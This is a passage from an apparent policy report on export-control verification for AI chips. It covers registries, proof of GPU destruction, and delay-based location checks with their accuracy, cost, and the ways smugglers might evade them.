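An auditor could check the workshop's records by adding the chips received to the chips it started with, then subtracting those sold and those destroyed. The result should equal the number of chips on the shelf. Here it is 0 + 8 − 6 − 2 = 0, and the shelf is empty. The books balance even though one GPU recorded as destroyed is running in someone else's server. They would also balance if the workshop had kept a good GPU and sold a dead one in its place. To catch either trick, the auditor needs an identifier for each chip and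 proof of what happened to the two that went to the recycler.

### Bankruptcy and used chips

In the example, the cloud company is still in business and can answer questions about the sale. If it goes bankrupt, its staff leave, its inventory system may be switched off, and an administrator sells the equipment to pay creditors. A lender that accepted the GPUs as collateral may take them directly. The administrator and the lender need permission for any transfer that the export rules restrict, just as the company did, but their main concern is to recover money, so a buyer who pays cash for a whole room of servers is attractive.

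Making the last holder responsible does little when that holder no longer exists. In that case, a registry could make the administrator or lender the temporary owner of record and require them to count the chips before selling any, because an auction may split the chips among twenty buyers.

The trade in used chips also weakens one of the main threats behind a registry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes relying heavily on chip companies' dependence on one another, and Convergence Analysis proposes threatening uncooperative firms with the loss of future supplies. That threat could work on a large cloud company that wants next year's GPUs, but a dealer who buys only from other dealers has less to lose. The registry could still attract honest dealers if buyers paid more for GPUs with clean records, or if Nvidia refused warranty service for GPUs without them.

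### Proof of destruction

An owner could remove a chip from a registry by falsely reporting that it had been destroyed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would therefore require verified decommissioning, much as for chemical or nuclear materials, so that nobody could quietly resell supposedly defunct chips. Under the draft treaty's more detailed rules, broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the technical body had certified their destruction. Inspectors would oversee the destruction, and owners could not salvage or resell components without permission.

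A witness can confirm that someone crushed a GPU, but not always which one. A working chip can sign a message with its device key just before it goes into the shredder, but if the chip is dead, the witness has to rely on the number on its label or board. An owner could put the label of a working GPU on a worthless one, have the worthless one destroyed and keep the working one. Checking a chip's key when a fault first appears would help if the chip still starts, and a laboratory might be able to identify some of the others, at some expense.

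The registry should keep the keys of destroyed chips. If one of those keys is later used to sign a message, either the certificate of destruction is false or somebody has copied the key, and both possibilities are worth investigating. This check only works if a new owner lets the chip sign messages.

An easier check is to compare the number of chips an operator says it has scrapped with the expected failure rate. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, an operator with 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year. If it claimed to have scrapped 500, an inspector would have good reason to visit. But the study covered only about a thousand GPUs at one site, or roughly five replacements a year, so a regulator would need data from many more operators before setting a limit. Shavit also proposes an investigation whenever one owner reports many chips lost or damaged beyond recognition.

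### Forged papers and independent records

The usual objection to registries and custody records is that people can forge documents, and Avellar and Grunewald largely accept it. They rate document checks as low in effectiveness and expect them to work on their own only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* similarly warns that without routine verification, custody systems could become "symbolic rather than operational".

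A consistent set of documents from several independent parties is harder to forge than a single document. A smuggler can invent a delivery receipt, but it is harder to make the airline's tracking data, the Malaysian customs entry and the warehouse log agree with it. Suppose a forger has an even chance of getting each of three documents past an auditor. If those chances are independent, the whole set passes one time in eight. If the forger owns the shipping agent and the warehouse, the chances are not independent, and the set could pass nearly half the time.

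Comparing records has already exposed gaps. Malaysian and Chinese trade statistics differ by billions of dollars, and Nvidia counted about 50,000 fewer GPUs at Megaspeed than Megaspeed had imported. If both the count and the import records had included serial numbers, comparing them would have produced a list of the missing GPUs. The list would not have shown where the GPUs were, but customs officers and repair shops in other countries could have looked for them. Such comparisons also take little work once the records are in one place. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that companies upload their documents to a BIS website and that language models do much of the reading.

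Independent records help least when all the parties make the same honest mistake. An airline knows a crate's weight and the destination on its label, but doesn't open it to read serial numbers. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men affiliated with Super Micro conspired to send servers to China, using non-working replicas with the right labels and serial-number stickers to satisfy inspectors. Shipping papers and an inventory could both match a room full of such replicas, but the replicas could not have signed a message with the missing GPUs' device keys.

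## Estimating a chip's location from signal delay

Timing a chip's reply can rule out some locations, while a valid signature alone does not confirm the chip's registered address. If a GPU registered in Johor, in southern Malaysia, answers a landmark server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds (ms), it can't be in Guangzhou, because no signal could travel there and back that quickly. The estimate is usually accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, but it relies on a physical limit rather than on what the owner reports.

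### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

GPS is the obvious alternative because it can place a receiver to within about 3 to 100 meters. But a chip would need an antenna, and satellite signals often can't get through data center walls, as AI Frontiers points out. Civilian GPS signals are also easy to imitate, and a receiver that picks up imitations will calculate a false position. Brass and Aarne's 2024 report for IAPS cites a demonstration that cost about $200. In another, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin steered a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

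Europe's Galileo satellites now send signals that a receiver can authenticate. A later outline from IAPS, which draws on interviews with seven professors, suggests using these signals as a supplement near borders. But the owner would have to install the antennas, and someone might still record the signals in one place and replay them in another.

An internet address is easier to obtain, since every connection has one, and commercial databases match addresses to places. But the address belongs to the connection, not the chip, so an operator in Shenzhen can send its traffic through a rented server in Kuala Lumpur, and the database will return Kuala Lumpur. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of location check as easy to defeat with virtual private networks or proxies. Phone masts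 and Wi-Fi networks can locate a device to within about 50 to 500 meters in a city, but this method too requires an antenna, and one researcher faked such a location for less than $120.

CSET judged the methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only delay-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria, and that all the others fell short on security. Delay-based checks are the least precise of the electronic methods. Satellite signals travel to the receiver in a nearly straight line, whereas internet traffic follows cables and passes through routers. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) says the main source of error is converting internet delays into distances, but notes that researchers generally consider measurement more accurate than looking up an address in a table.

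### The protocol, message by message

A GPU generally can't run a network connection by itself, so the server's main processor (CPU) does it on the GPU's behalf. In the IAPS outline, with the details of the signed exchange filled in, a check would go roughly like this:

1. The operator configures its firewall to let the landmark servers' messages through, since most firewalls would block them.
2. The CPU opens an encrypted connection to one landmark and passes on the GPU's certificates. The landmark looks up the GPU's declared location in the chip registry, if there is one.
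3. That landmark gives the GPU's network address to other landmarks within range of the declared location.
4. Each landmark generates a nonce, starts its clock and sends the nonce.
5. The CPU hands the nonce to the GPU, which signs it. The CPU sends the signed reply back.
6. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature.
7. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time.
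8. Each landmark converts its shortest time into a distance, signs the result and shares it. Together, the distances define a region in which the GPU could be.

The landmark times the whole round trip with its own clock, so the chip's clock doesn't need to be accurate. Timing only one direction would require two synchronized clocks, one of them in a building the operator controls.

The chip could also start the exchange. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which a secure device times a landmark's reply, possibly without identifying itself. It could then sign a statement that it was in an allowed area, without revealing even its approximate location. This protects privacy better but requires a trustworthy clock on the device and much more trust in its software.

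If the CPU could answer in the GPU's place, the landmark would measure the distance to the CPU, and the GPU could be in another country. The outline therefore requires the GPU to sign the messages and the CPU only to relay them. In some newer products the CPU and GPU are in the same unit, which limits how far apart they can be.

### From delay to distance

Let *d* be the straight-line distance between the landmark and the chip, and *v* the fastest speed at which a signal can travel. The message has to cover at least *d* in each direction, which takes at least 2*d*/*v*. The chip also needs some time to process the message. If *p* is the least time in which it could possibly do so, the round-trip time *T* satisfies

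*T* ≥ *p* + 2*d*/*v*,

and therefore

*d* ≤ *v*(*T* − *p*)/2.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds about 100 km to the maximum possible distance at fiber speed, or 150 km at vacuum speed.

For the GPU in Johor, *T* is 8 ms. If the verifier does not know how fast the chip can sign, the cautious choice is to set *p* to zero. The GPU is then at most 200 × 8/2 = 800 km from Singapore if the signal traveled through fiber, and at most 300 × 8/2 = 1,200 km away whatever it traveled through. A reply from Guangzhou, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 ms through fiber, or just over 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum.

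Hainan, the large Chinese island closest to Singapore, is nearly 2,000 km away, so any reply within about 13 ms rules it out too, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. A GPU in Johor is only a few tens of kilometers from the landmark, so its signal covers the distance in well under a millisecond, which leaves more than 12 ms for signing and network delays.

Setting *v* to the speed of light in fiber gives a tighter limit, but radio and laser links through air or space are faster than fiber, so a determined smuggler might beat it. No signal can beat the speed of light in a vacuum, but using that speed makes every circle 50% wider, so more honest owners will be unable to prove that their chips are outside a restricted country.

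Signing time can greatly loosen the limit. The security processor that signs is a small part of the GPU and might take several milliseconds or longer to produce a signature. Suppose it took between 20 and 24 ms. If the verifier set *p* to zero, signing alone would add at least 2,000 km to the limit at fiber speed, and the GPU in Johor could never answer within 13 ms. If the verifier subtracted 20 ms, the remaining variation would add at most 400 km. It should not subtract the average of 22 ms, because a chip that signed in 20 ms would then seem up to 200 km closer than it was.

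The GPU could avoid this by signing before the timing starts. The GPU and the landmark could use the slow signature once to agree on a temporary secret. The GPU could then answer each nonce with a short code computed from that secret, which takes far less time than signing. The secret would have to stay inside the GPU, because otherwise the CPU could answer in the GPU's place.

### Why a slow reply proves little

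The formula gives a maximum distance but no minimum. A fast reply proves that the chip is near, while a slow one may come from a distant chip, a busy network, an indirect cable route or an operator who delayed it on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* treats round-trip time as one-sided evidence because a host can lengthen it but cannot make it shorter than the time the signal needs to travel.

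Ordinary routing alone can make a reply very slow. The 2024 IAPS report traces a packet of data from Moscow to New York that went by way of Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It traveled about 11,050 km between two cities 7,500 km apart. The report also gives average delays between data centers in several cities, which show how loose the limits can be:

| Route | Straight-line distance | Round-trip time | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
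|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo–Osaka | 400 km | 9.3 ms | 930 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai–Osaka | 1,350 km | 48.5 ms | 4,850 km | 7,270 km |
| Seoul–Shanghai | 870 km | 356 ms | None | None |
| Seoul–Bratislava | 8,200 km | 349 ms | None | None |

The last two routes give no useful limit on distance because 350 ms is enough time for a signal to reach any point on Earth and return. Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is, yet replies from Shanghai took slightly longer.

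IAPS uses the Osaka figures to show what a regulator could conclude. In its example, a Japanese company buys a GPU and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Assuming the signal travels at fiber speed, the delay puts the GPU within 930 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company instead resells the GPU to a buyer in Shanghai, the delay puts it only within 4,850 km. The regulator would then know only that the GPU might be in China, and would have to investigate.

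At vacuum speed, however, the limit for the GPU in Tokyo would be 1,400 km, which just includes Shanghai, so the delay could no longer rule out that the GPU was in China. IAPS tested this approach with real delays between servers and estimated that chips near a landmark might respond too slowly in more than half of cases. The estimate comes from a moderate amount of experimentation, not a controlled trial, but it is a serious concern for anyone who wants to use the stricter limit without placing landmarks closer to the chips.

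The method is therefore best used as a test that an owner can pass. A reply within the time limit clears the chip, while a slower one does not settle where the chip is. O'Gara and colleagues similarly describe location verification as a cheap way for owners to show that they still have their chips. This puts some of the work on the owner, who has a reason to fix a bad network connection if slow replies lead to an inspection.

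### Repeated measurements and several landmarks

Repeating a measurement helps because congestion can only add time. Every reply gives a valid upper limit on the chip's distance, so the verifier can keep only the fastest. Suppose one message in five meets no queue. If the messages are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through without waiting is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent.

Messages sent within a few seconds of each other are not really independent, because congestion may last for minutes or hours. The IAPS outline therefore proposes comparing results over several hours or days before flagging a chip. Repetition does not remove the delay added by an indirect cable route, which affects every message.

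A second landmark can help with that, since its messages may take a better route, and it also narrows the region. Suppose landmarks in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km apart, both receive replies in 4 ms. At fiber speed, the chip must lie within 400 km of each city. The two circles overlap in an area a little more than half the size of either one, and a third landmark off to one side would reduce it further.

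Landmarks can also measure the delays between one another. Because their locations are known, these measurements show how delay relates to distance on a region's networks. The outline recommends fitting a curve that lies above about 95 percent of the measured distances, then using it to convert a chip's delay into a maximum distance. This maximum is tighter than the speed-of-light limit, but it is statistical, since about one in 20 of the measured distances lies above the curve. A chip with an unusually direct connection could also be farther away than the curve indicates. For enforcement, it would be safer to use the speed-of-light limit to clear chips and the curve to decide which of the remaining chips to investigate first.

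### Where to put the landmarks

A landmark can show that a chip is outside restricted countries only if the upper limit it sets on the chip's distance is shorter than the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted country. Singapore has a margin of almost 2,000 km, so it is a good place for a landmark to check chips in Malaysia, a suspected smuggling route. The margins are even larger in much of the world. The 2024 IAPS report estimates that a few landmarks each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each large city or subregion. The report estimates a total of several dozen landmarks at most.

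Estimating a chip's location anywhere in the world takes more landmarks than ruling out that it is in a restricted country. According to AI Frontiers, research suggests that fewer than 500 landmarks can give good accuracy worldwide. Governments or chip companies could rent cloud servers to use as landmarks instead of building their own.

A landmark's network connection matters as well as its distance from the chip. The IAPS outline recommends data centers that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers, and warns against those whose traffic first crosses a cloud company's private network, which can add delay. Following this advice may rule out some of the cheapest servers to rent. In countries with less developed networks, providers sometimes route even domestic traffic through another country, so a landmark in the same city as the chip may still receive slow replies.

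Chips near borders are the hardest to locate by signal delay. The centers of Hong Kong and Shenzhen are about 30 km apart. To rule out central Shenzhen, a landmark in central Hong Kong would need to receive a reply within 0.3 ms, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in fiber, or 0.2 ms, assuming the speed of light in a vacuum, after subtracting processing time. A few routers or a small variation in the time the chip takes to sign its reply could add that much delay, and a data center in northern Hong Kong might be only a few kilometers from Shenzhen. Since 2020, US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China, so US enforcement usually doesn't depend on which of the two cities a chip is in. An agreement that treated them separately would need another kind of evidence.

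Other short distances do matter for US enforcement. Gdansk in Poland is roughly 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, a round trip of 1 ms at fiber speed. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, a round trip of 1.3 ms. The outline calls for especially dense coverage around Taiwan and near the border between the two Koreas. A dense network could make the method workable in such places, but only if signing times were very consistent.

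A landmark in the same building or on the same street as the chip could give a much more precise result, because the signal would cross hardly any network. At that range, the main source of error is uncertainty about processing time, and 0.1 ms of uncertainty corresponds to 10 km at fiber speed. Even with a very good landmark, it would be hard to tell which of two neighboring data centers a GPU was in.

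### The H100 prototype and the published experiments

Someone has already built a prototype for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as rudimentary but successful, though they don't give its design, error or false alarm rate. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also mentions a demonstration on H100s. The prototype is evidence that an H100 can take part in a timed exchange, but it doesn't show how well a network of landmarks would work across thousands of data centers. Nvidia has since developed its own software that uses the same principle, measuring delays to servers the company runs.

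The accuracy figures come from other experiments, most of them on ordinary networked computers:

- In a European experiment that the IAPS outline cites, researchers chose 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 nodes and located machines to within about 100 km.
- *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working service with global coverage and a particular focus on the United States, where it used 450 landmarks, according to the outline. It located addresses to within 100 km across a large fraction of the area. The system can also tolerate some dishonest landmarks.
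- *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* combined network delays with a physical fingerprint of rented GPUs. It located a B200 to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, but a V100 only to within 298 km because the nearest usable landmark was farther away.

The B200 and V100 results are the most relevant because they come from data-center GPUs. The difference between them has little to do with the chips. A regulator could probably have improved the V100 result by renting a server closer to the chip.

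Estimates of the best possible accuracy vary. The 2024 IAPS report cites an algorithm with a median error below 10 km, given excellent landmark coverage. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Half of the results are worse than the median, and the bad results matter most for export enforcement. Even if the average error is 50 km, a data center that reports its location truthfully could appear to be 2,000 km away because of its own connection.

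For most countries, though, this accuracy is enough. The outline puts the requirement at tens to low hundreds of kilometers, which would usually show whether a chip was still in the country where it was supposed to be. For a chip in Johor, a 100 km error doesn't matter if the regulator only wants to know whether the chip is in China, but it does matter if the license names a particular building or the regulator wants to know whether the chip has crossed the strait to Singapore.

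False alarms are harder to assess than location errors because their number depends on where the regulator sets the time limit. If a network checks a million chips every day, all of them where their owners say they are, and 1 percent answer too slowly, it will raise 10,000 false alarms a day. If the regulator flagged a chip only after three failures in a row, and the failures were independent, only about one chip in a million would be flagged over any three days. But a chip with a bad network route today will probably have the same route tomorrow, so the real number would be higher.

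Chips in one building usually share a connection, which makes the problem more manageable. When the connection is slow, thousands of GPUs may fail together, and a single call to the operator might explain all the failures. IAPS expects regulators to watch individual chips less than groups of chips, such as those bought by one company. A few GPUs that fail while their neighbors pass would be much more suspicious than a whole data center that becomes slow overnight. However, a smuggler could also move all the chips in a data center.

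### What it would cost

The method needs software on the chips or servers and a network of landmarks. Nvidia's GPUs already have device keys and a security processor, so it may not require new hardware. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who used to work on firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think the software update would be much work for Nvidia.

Published cost estimates differ, partly because of confusion about their source. Avellar and Grunewald give less than $1 million for developing the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, and credit both figures to Brass and Aarne. But Brass and Aarne's 2024 report for IAPS estimates that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It puts each landmark server at $1,500 to $3,000 upfront, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year, and calls these figures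 extremely tentative. At those prices, 36 landmarks would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years.

The higher estimate may assume a denser network. For example, 500 landmarks at $5,000 to $25,000 each would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That would be reasonable for locating chips to within about 100 km in many countries, while the lower estimate fits a network that only has to rule out China and a few other places. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the value of the chips. For a network covering a million chips that each sell for tens of thousands of dollars, it would be $12.50 per chip a year.

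In 2026 CSET called the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than the 2024 estimate. The expense goes beyond the landmark servers, because operators have to change their firewalls and keep the connection working, and someone has to investigate chips that fail the location check. If there are many false alarms, investigating them could easily cost more than the servers.

Estimates of how long it would take also differ. Avellar and Grunewald say the method could be in place in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as high but allows two to four years. A year seems plausible for a first network covering new GPUs in a few countries, since the servers are ordinary and the keys are already in the chips. Older GPUs would take longer, because each operator would have to install the update on machines it already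 owns.

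## How location checks can be deceived and what defends against it

A delay-based location check is reliable only if the device key is secret, the reply comes from the chip itself, the landmark servers are trustworthy, no signal travels faster than the verifier assumes, and the chip responds at all. A smuggler can defeat the check by violating any one of these conditions, but some are much easier to violate than others, since anyone can unplug a chip but copying a key out of the silicon probably takes a laboratory.

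IAPS sorts possible attackers into three classes. Minimally adversarial ones, such as US technology companies, would spend little on cheating and strongly want to avoid discovery. Covertly adversarial ones, such as international shell companies, would spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. Openly adversarial ones, such as a rogue state's intelligence agency, would spend a great deal and don't mind discovery. Most published methods for locating computers by signal delay address only the first class, because their designers worried that cloud companies might break their contracts by moving customers' data abroad to save money.

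### The device key stays secret

If someone copies a chip's key, another machine can sign messages as that chip. The machine could be in Johor and answer a landmark in Singapore within 2 ms while the GPU runs in Shenzhen. This is the most damaging failure because the verifier sees only fast, valid replies.

Nvidia did not design its attestation for smuggling cases, where the party hosting the chip is the suspect. Its confidential mode does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to Gu and colleagues. AMD's equivalent for server processors likewise relies on the host not to attack the silicon, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). That is a reasonable assumption about a large cloud company with a reputation to protect, but not about a suspected smuggler. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that in 2025 researchers disclosed two practical ways to extract secrets from trusted hardware, given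 physical access to the machine. Both concern server processors, so they do not show that anyone has copied a key from the fuses of an Nvidia GPU.

Each GPU has its own key, which limits the damage if one is stolen. If stealing a key required opening up the chip, an attacker would have to repeat the work thousands of times and would probably ruin some expensive hardware. A firmware flaw that exposed keys would be more serious, since it might affect a whole generation of GPUs. Nvidia could fix the flaw, but it could not replace keys already burned into the chips. A chip registry could reveal a copied key if it were used in two places at once, though a careful smuggler would stop the real GPU from responding to location checks.

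Physically protecting the chip's key is the more direct defense. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip and a small secure processor. The chip might destroy itself if someone tried to extract the key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* predicts that better protection of the key would make location checks "much more trustworthy" than anything based on existing chips.

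### Fingerprints in place of keys

A verifier could also identify a GPU without relying on the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes recognizing each GPU by small manufacturing differences that affect how it runs a program. Someone would run the program on every GPU before it is sold and store the results. Later, a landmark would request a new run from the GPU and check both the result and the response time.

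In the fingerprinting program, processing units across the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms the fingerprint. The landmark sends a number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so the operator can't reuse an old answer.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s. They used two seeds and ran the program ten times per seed on each GPU, 480 runs in all. Of each ten runs, eight served as the stored record and two as later checks. Matching a single check to the closest stored fingerprint identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Using two checks and taking the better match raised this to 100 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 98.5 to 100), which is the basis for the paper's claim of "up to 100%" accuracy.

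The result is promising, but the sample was only 24 GPUs. At the lower end of that interval, a verifier would misidentify 15,000 of a million GPUs, and a million are harder to tell apart than 24. The experiment also did not establish that fingerprints stay the same after transport, a restart or a change in temperature.

Timing may be a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1 percent variation is 29 ms, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fiber and back. The running time would therefore have to be extremely consistent, and it would have to be impossible to speed the program up or simulate the GPU quickly enough to answer in its place. Tee and Happel say establishing this would probably take several rounds of deliberate attacks and redesign. They also suggest developing many such programs and keeping some secret until needed.

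*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* provides some evidence that its memory-timing fingerprint is stable. The fingerprint barely changed on an RTX 5090 graphics card during six hours at full load. It also distinguished that card perfectly from a GPU of a different model, but this doesn't show whether the method could distinguish two GPUs of the same model, such as two H200s.

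Neither kind of fingerprint would help with a GPU that disappeared before anyone recorded it.

### The reply comes from the chip itself

Even if the device key stays secret, the server's CPU could answer in the GPU's place by obtaining the temporary secret that allows faster replies. Because the operator controls the CPU, exploiting a software flaw that exposed this secret would require skill but not a laboratory.

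The defense is to keep every secret inside the GPU and treat the rest of the server as untrusted, including the confidential virtual machine that Nvidia's attestation normally uses. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises this virtual machine undermines the whole system, because it has full privileges to configure the GPU. A smuggler might not need to compromise it, since they may be the customer who set it up.

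An accomplice near the landmark who lacks the secret can only forward messages to the distant GPU, and forwarding adds the delay that the distance bound measures.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the server from the exchange by putting a 5G radio and a cryptographic engine in the same package as the GPU. The package would connect to a private 5G cell at the data center, run by a licensed carrier or another independent operator. The verifier would check which cell the chip reported using against the carrier's records, so a smuggler could not simply set up an imitation cell. However, the verifier would have to trust the carrier, which may be difficult in a country whose government wants the chips.

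Quantum physics may eventually offer another defense. *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows* (Zorz, 2026) reports that physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have used entangled photons to check a party's claimed position. Accomplices who could copy and share an ordinary message cannot perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Data centers would presumably need special optical equipment, so using this method for millions of GPUs is a distant prospect.

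### The landmarks are honest

An attacker who controls a landmark can report any response time without touching the chip or the network. If the verifier needs only one fast reply to clear a chip, a single corrupt landmark near the declared address can clear a chip that is somewhere else. The verifier should therefore require agreement among several landmarks run by different companies.

States are the most plausible attackers here, especially if the landmarks are on their territory. Landmarks in China would locate chips there more precisely, but the 2024 IAPS report warns that Chinese agents could probably get physical access to them. Placing many landmarks close to the chips makes most false locations harder to sustain, but it also gives attackers more servers to target. The later IAPS outline recommends a method that stays accurate when some of the landmarks are compromised. Landmarks could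 also use attestation to prove that nobody has altered their measuring software.

Requiring agreement also guards against honest mistakes. When *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* located a B200, 169 volunteer-run probes responded. One recorded a reply in less than a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its distant registered position, so that position was evidently wrong. With that probe excluded, the other 168 placed the GPU within 44 km of the data center the provider had named.

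If the chip measures its own distance from the landmarks, it also has to verify that they are genuine. An expert quoted by Semiconductor Engineering pointed out that the operator of a private data center could run impostor servers next to the chip, which would then calculate the wrong location. Landmarks can prevent this by authenticating their messages. The problem is smaller when the landmarks do the timing, because a regulator can ignore any result not signed by one of its own landmarks.

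### No signal is faster than the verifier assumes

Adding delay to a chip's replies cannot make it look nearer, but it can deceive a verifier who checks only whether the chip could be at its registered location. Suppose a GPU registered in Gdansk is actually in Kaliningrad, Russia. If its replies are slow, the area where it could be will include both cities. The GPU will pass that check, but it will fail one that requires proof that it is not in Russia.

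Deliberate delay is also more dangerous if the verifier calculates a single best estimate of the chip's position. An attacker could shift the estimate to the wrong region by delaying replies to some landmarks but not others. IAPS considers this feasible for a dedicated state but much harder than delaying all replies equally.

A time limit based on typical internet speeds can be too generous. Suppose replies from 500 km away usually take 15 ms, so a verifier treats any reply within 15 ms as proof that the chip is within 500 km. On a direct private line, without queues or detours, a signal could travel 1,500 km through fiber and back in that time, so a chip well outside the 500 km circle could pass. IAPS doubts that covertly or openly adversarial groups would have much trouble getting such a line, and many probably have access to one already. It found that research on these methods generally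 assumes, often without saying so, that attackers don't have one.

Basing the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum restores the guarantee, at the price of more failures among honest chips.

The limit also has to allow for variation in honest replies, and each millisecond of allowance lets an attacker add about 100 km of fiber. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated how much a better connection could reduce this variation, setting the limit so that 99.9 percent of honest replies would pass. The limit was 39.28 ms above the fastest honest reply with ordinary 5G and 2.60 ms above it with a low-latency 5G service. With the low-latency service, the verifier rejected every reply that had traveled through an extra 300 km or more of fiber, compared with 2,000 km for ordinary 5G. However, they simulated one device on an otherwise empty cell and do not claim that a real cell would perform as well.

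### The chip answers

The easiest way to defeat a location check is to keep the chip from responding. An owner can cut the power or the network connection, and if the check depends on a program on the server, the operator can remove it. A regulator therefore needs a separate policy on what to infer when a chip doesn't respond. The IAPS outline would require owners to report events such as a resale or decommissioning, so that there is a record of why a chip went offline.

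Attackers could also overload the landmarks with traffic, which would make honest chips appear silent too. The outline proposes spreading landmarks across many providers and repeating the measurements, since most such attacks last only hours.

A stronger defense is to stop the chip from working unless it passes its location checks. Rajaraman and colleagues propose giving a chip a short "execution lease" each time it passes. A chip that missed a check would stop computing when its lease expired and resume after its next pass. They prefer this to an earlier design that permanently disables a chip after one failure. In their tests on simulated response times, the permanent lock disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks, while the leases never stopped an honest chip for more than one check.

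The verifier would also flag any chip that failed at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. A chip at its reported location that fails one check in 1,000, independently each time, has only about a one-in-a-million chance of failing nine or more in a given set of 1,000. With leases, though, a long landmark outage could shut down honest operators' data centers. Leases also need hardware that the operator can't bypass.

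### Software, firmware and tamper-resistant hardware

The defenses that protect best generally take the longest to deploy:

| Where the check runs | What it adds | Main weakness | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | Basic reports from cooperative owners | Operator can remove it | Available now |
| Firmware on the GPU | Timed replies that the server cannot produce itself | Physical theft of the key | About a year |
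| Enclosure added to finished chips | Resistance to physical tampering | Someone has to find and fit each chip | Longer than firmware, shorter than a new chip design |
| Protection built into new chips | Resistance to tampering, and possibly leases | Does not cover chips already sold | At least one new chip design |

The one-year estimate for firmware is from Avellar and Grunewald. An owner might refuse to install the update, but attestation includes the firmware version, so a landmark could reject replies from chips running older versions.

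Adding an enclosure to finished chips could be quicker than designing new chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, partly because the secure processor can be much simpler than an AI chip. To enclose chips already sold, a government would first have to find them through owners' reports, intelligence or whistleblowers, so smuggled chips would be the last to get an enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues regard tamper resistance as an open problem and also list cost, effects on operations and lead time as concerns.

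Starting with firmware seems better than waiting for tamper-resistant hardware. If governments waited, every chip sold in the meantime would have weaker protection or none, and many would remain useful for years. Starting with firmware would also show how often legitimate chips fail the check, which regulators should know before they let a failed check shut a chip down.

### Whether an imperfect check is worth having

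Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be useful even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evading it raises their costs. IAPS compares such a check to a spam filter, which stops most crude attempts but not the best ones. Feldgoise agreed in his interview with Tavenner that the extra costs could deter some smuggling, but said that exactly how much is "unknowable".

How well a location check deters smuggling depends partly on whether the cost of deceiving it is per chip or shared. Copying a key from each chip costs about as much for the thousandth chip as for the first, while the cost of a private line is spread across all the smuggler's chips. If setting up a deception cost $1 million, it would add $10,000 per chip for a smuggler with 100 chips, but only $20 per chip for one with 50,000. A check that smugglers could defeat this way would mainly deter the small ones, who matter least.

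Large-scale smugglers have more chances to make a mistake, however. If each chip had an independent one-in-10,000 chance per year of exposing the scheme, a smuggler with 100 chips would have about a 1 percent chance of being discovered in a year. With 50,000 chips, the chance would be more than 99 percent. Real mistakes are not independent, but someone would still have to maintain the deception every day across thousands of chips, through repairs and network changes.

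A more serious objection is that a false pass could do harm. A seller could cite it as evidence that it had no reason to suspect a customer, and BIS might send its few investigators elsewhere. This matters less if the check is added to existing controls. But O'Gara and colleagues also discuss using reliable location checks to avoid extending export controls to more countries, or even to relax existing ones, and note that relaxing them might require extremely high confidence. A firmware check probably can't provide that if an attacker might extract the chip's key, though it is still well worth adding to existing controls.

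## Inspections, returned chips and shipment trackers

The most direct way to check whether a chip is at its registered address is to visit the site. An inspector doesn't need landmark servers or assumptions about signal speed, and can examine chips that are switched off or still in their boxes. But visits are slow and expensive. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but would reserve it for high-risk exports and for sites where a cheaper check has suggested a problem.

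### On-site inspection

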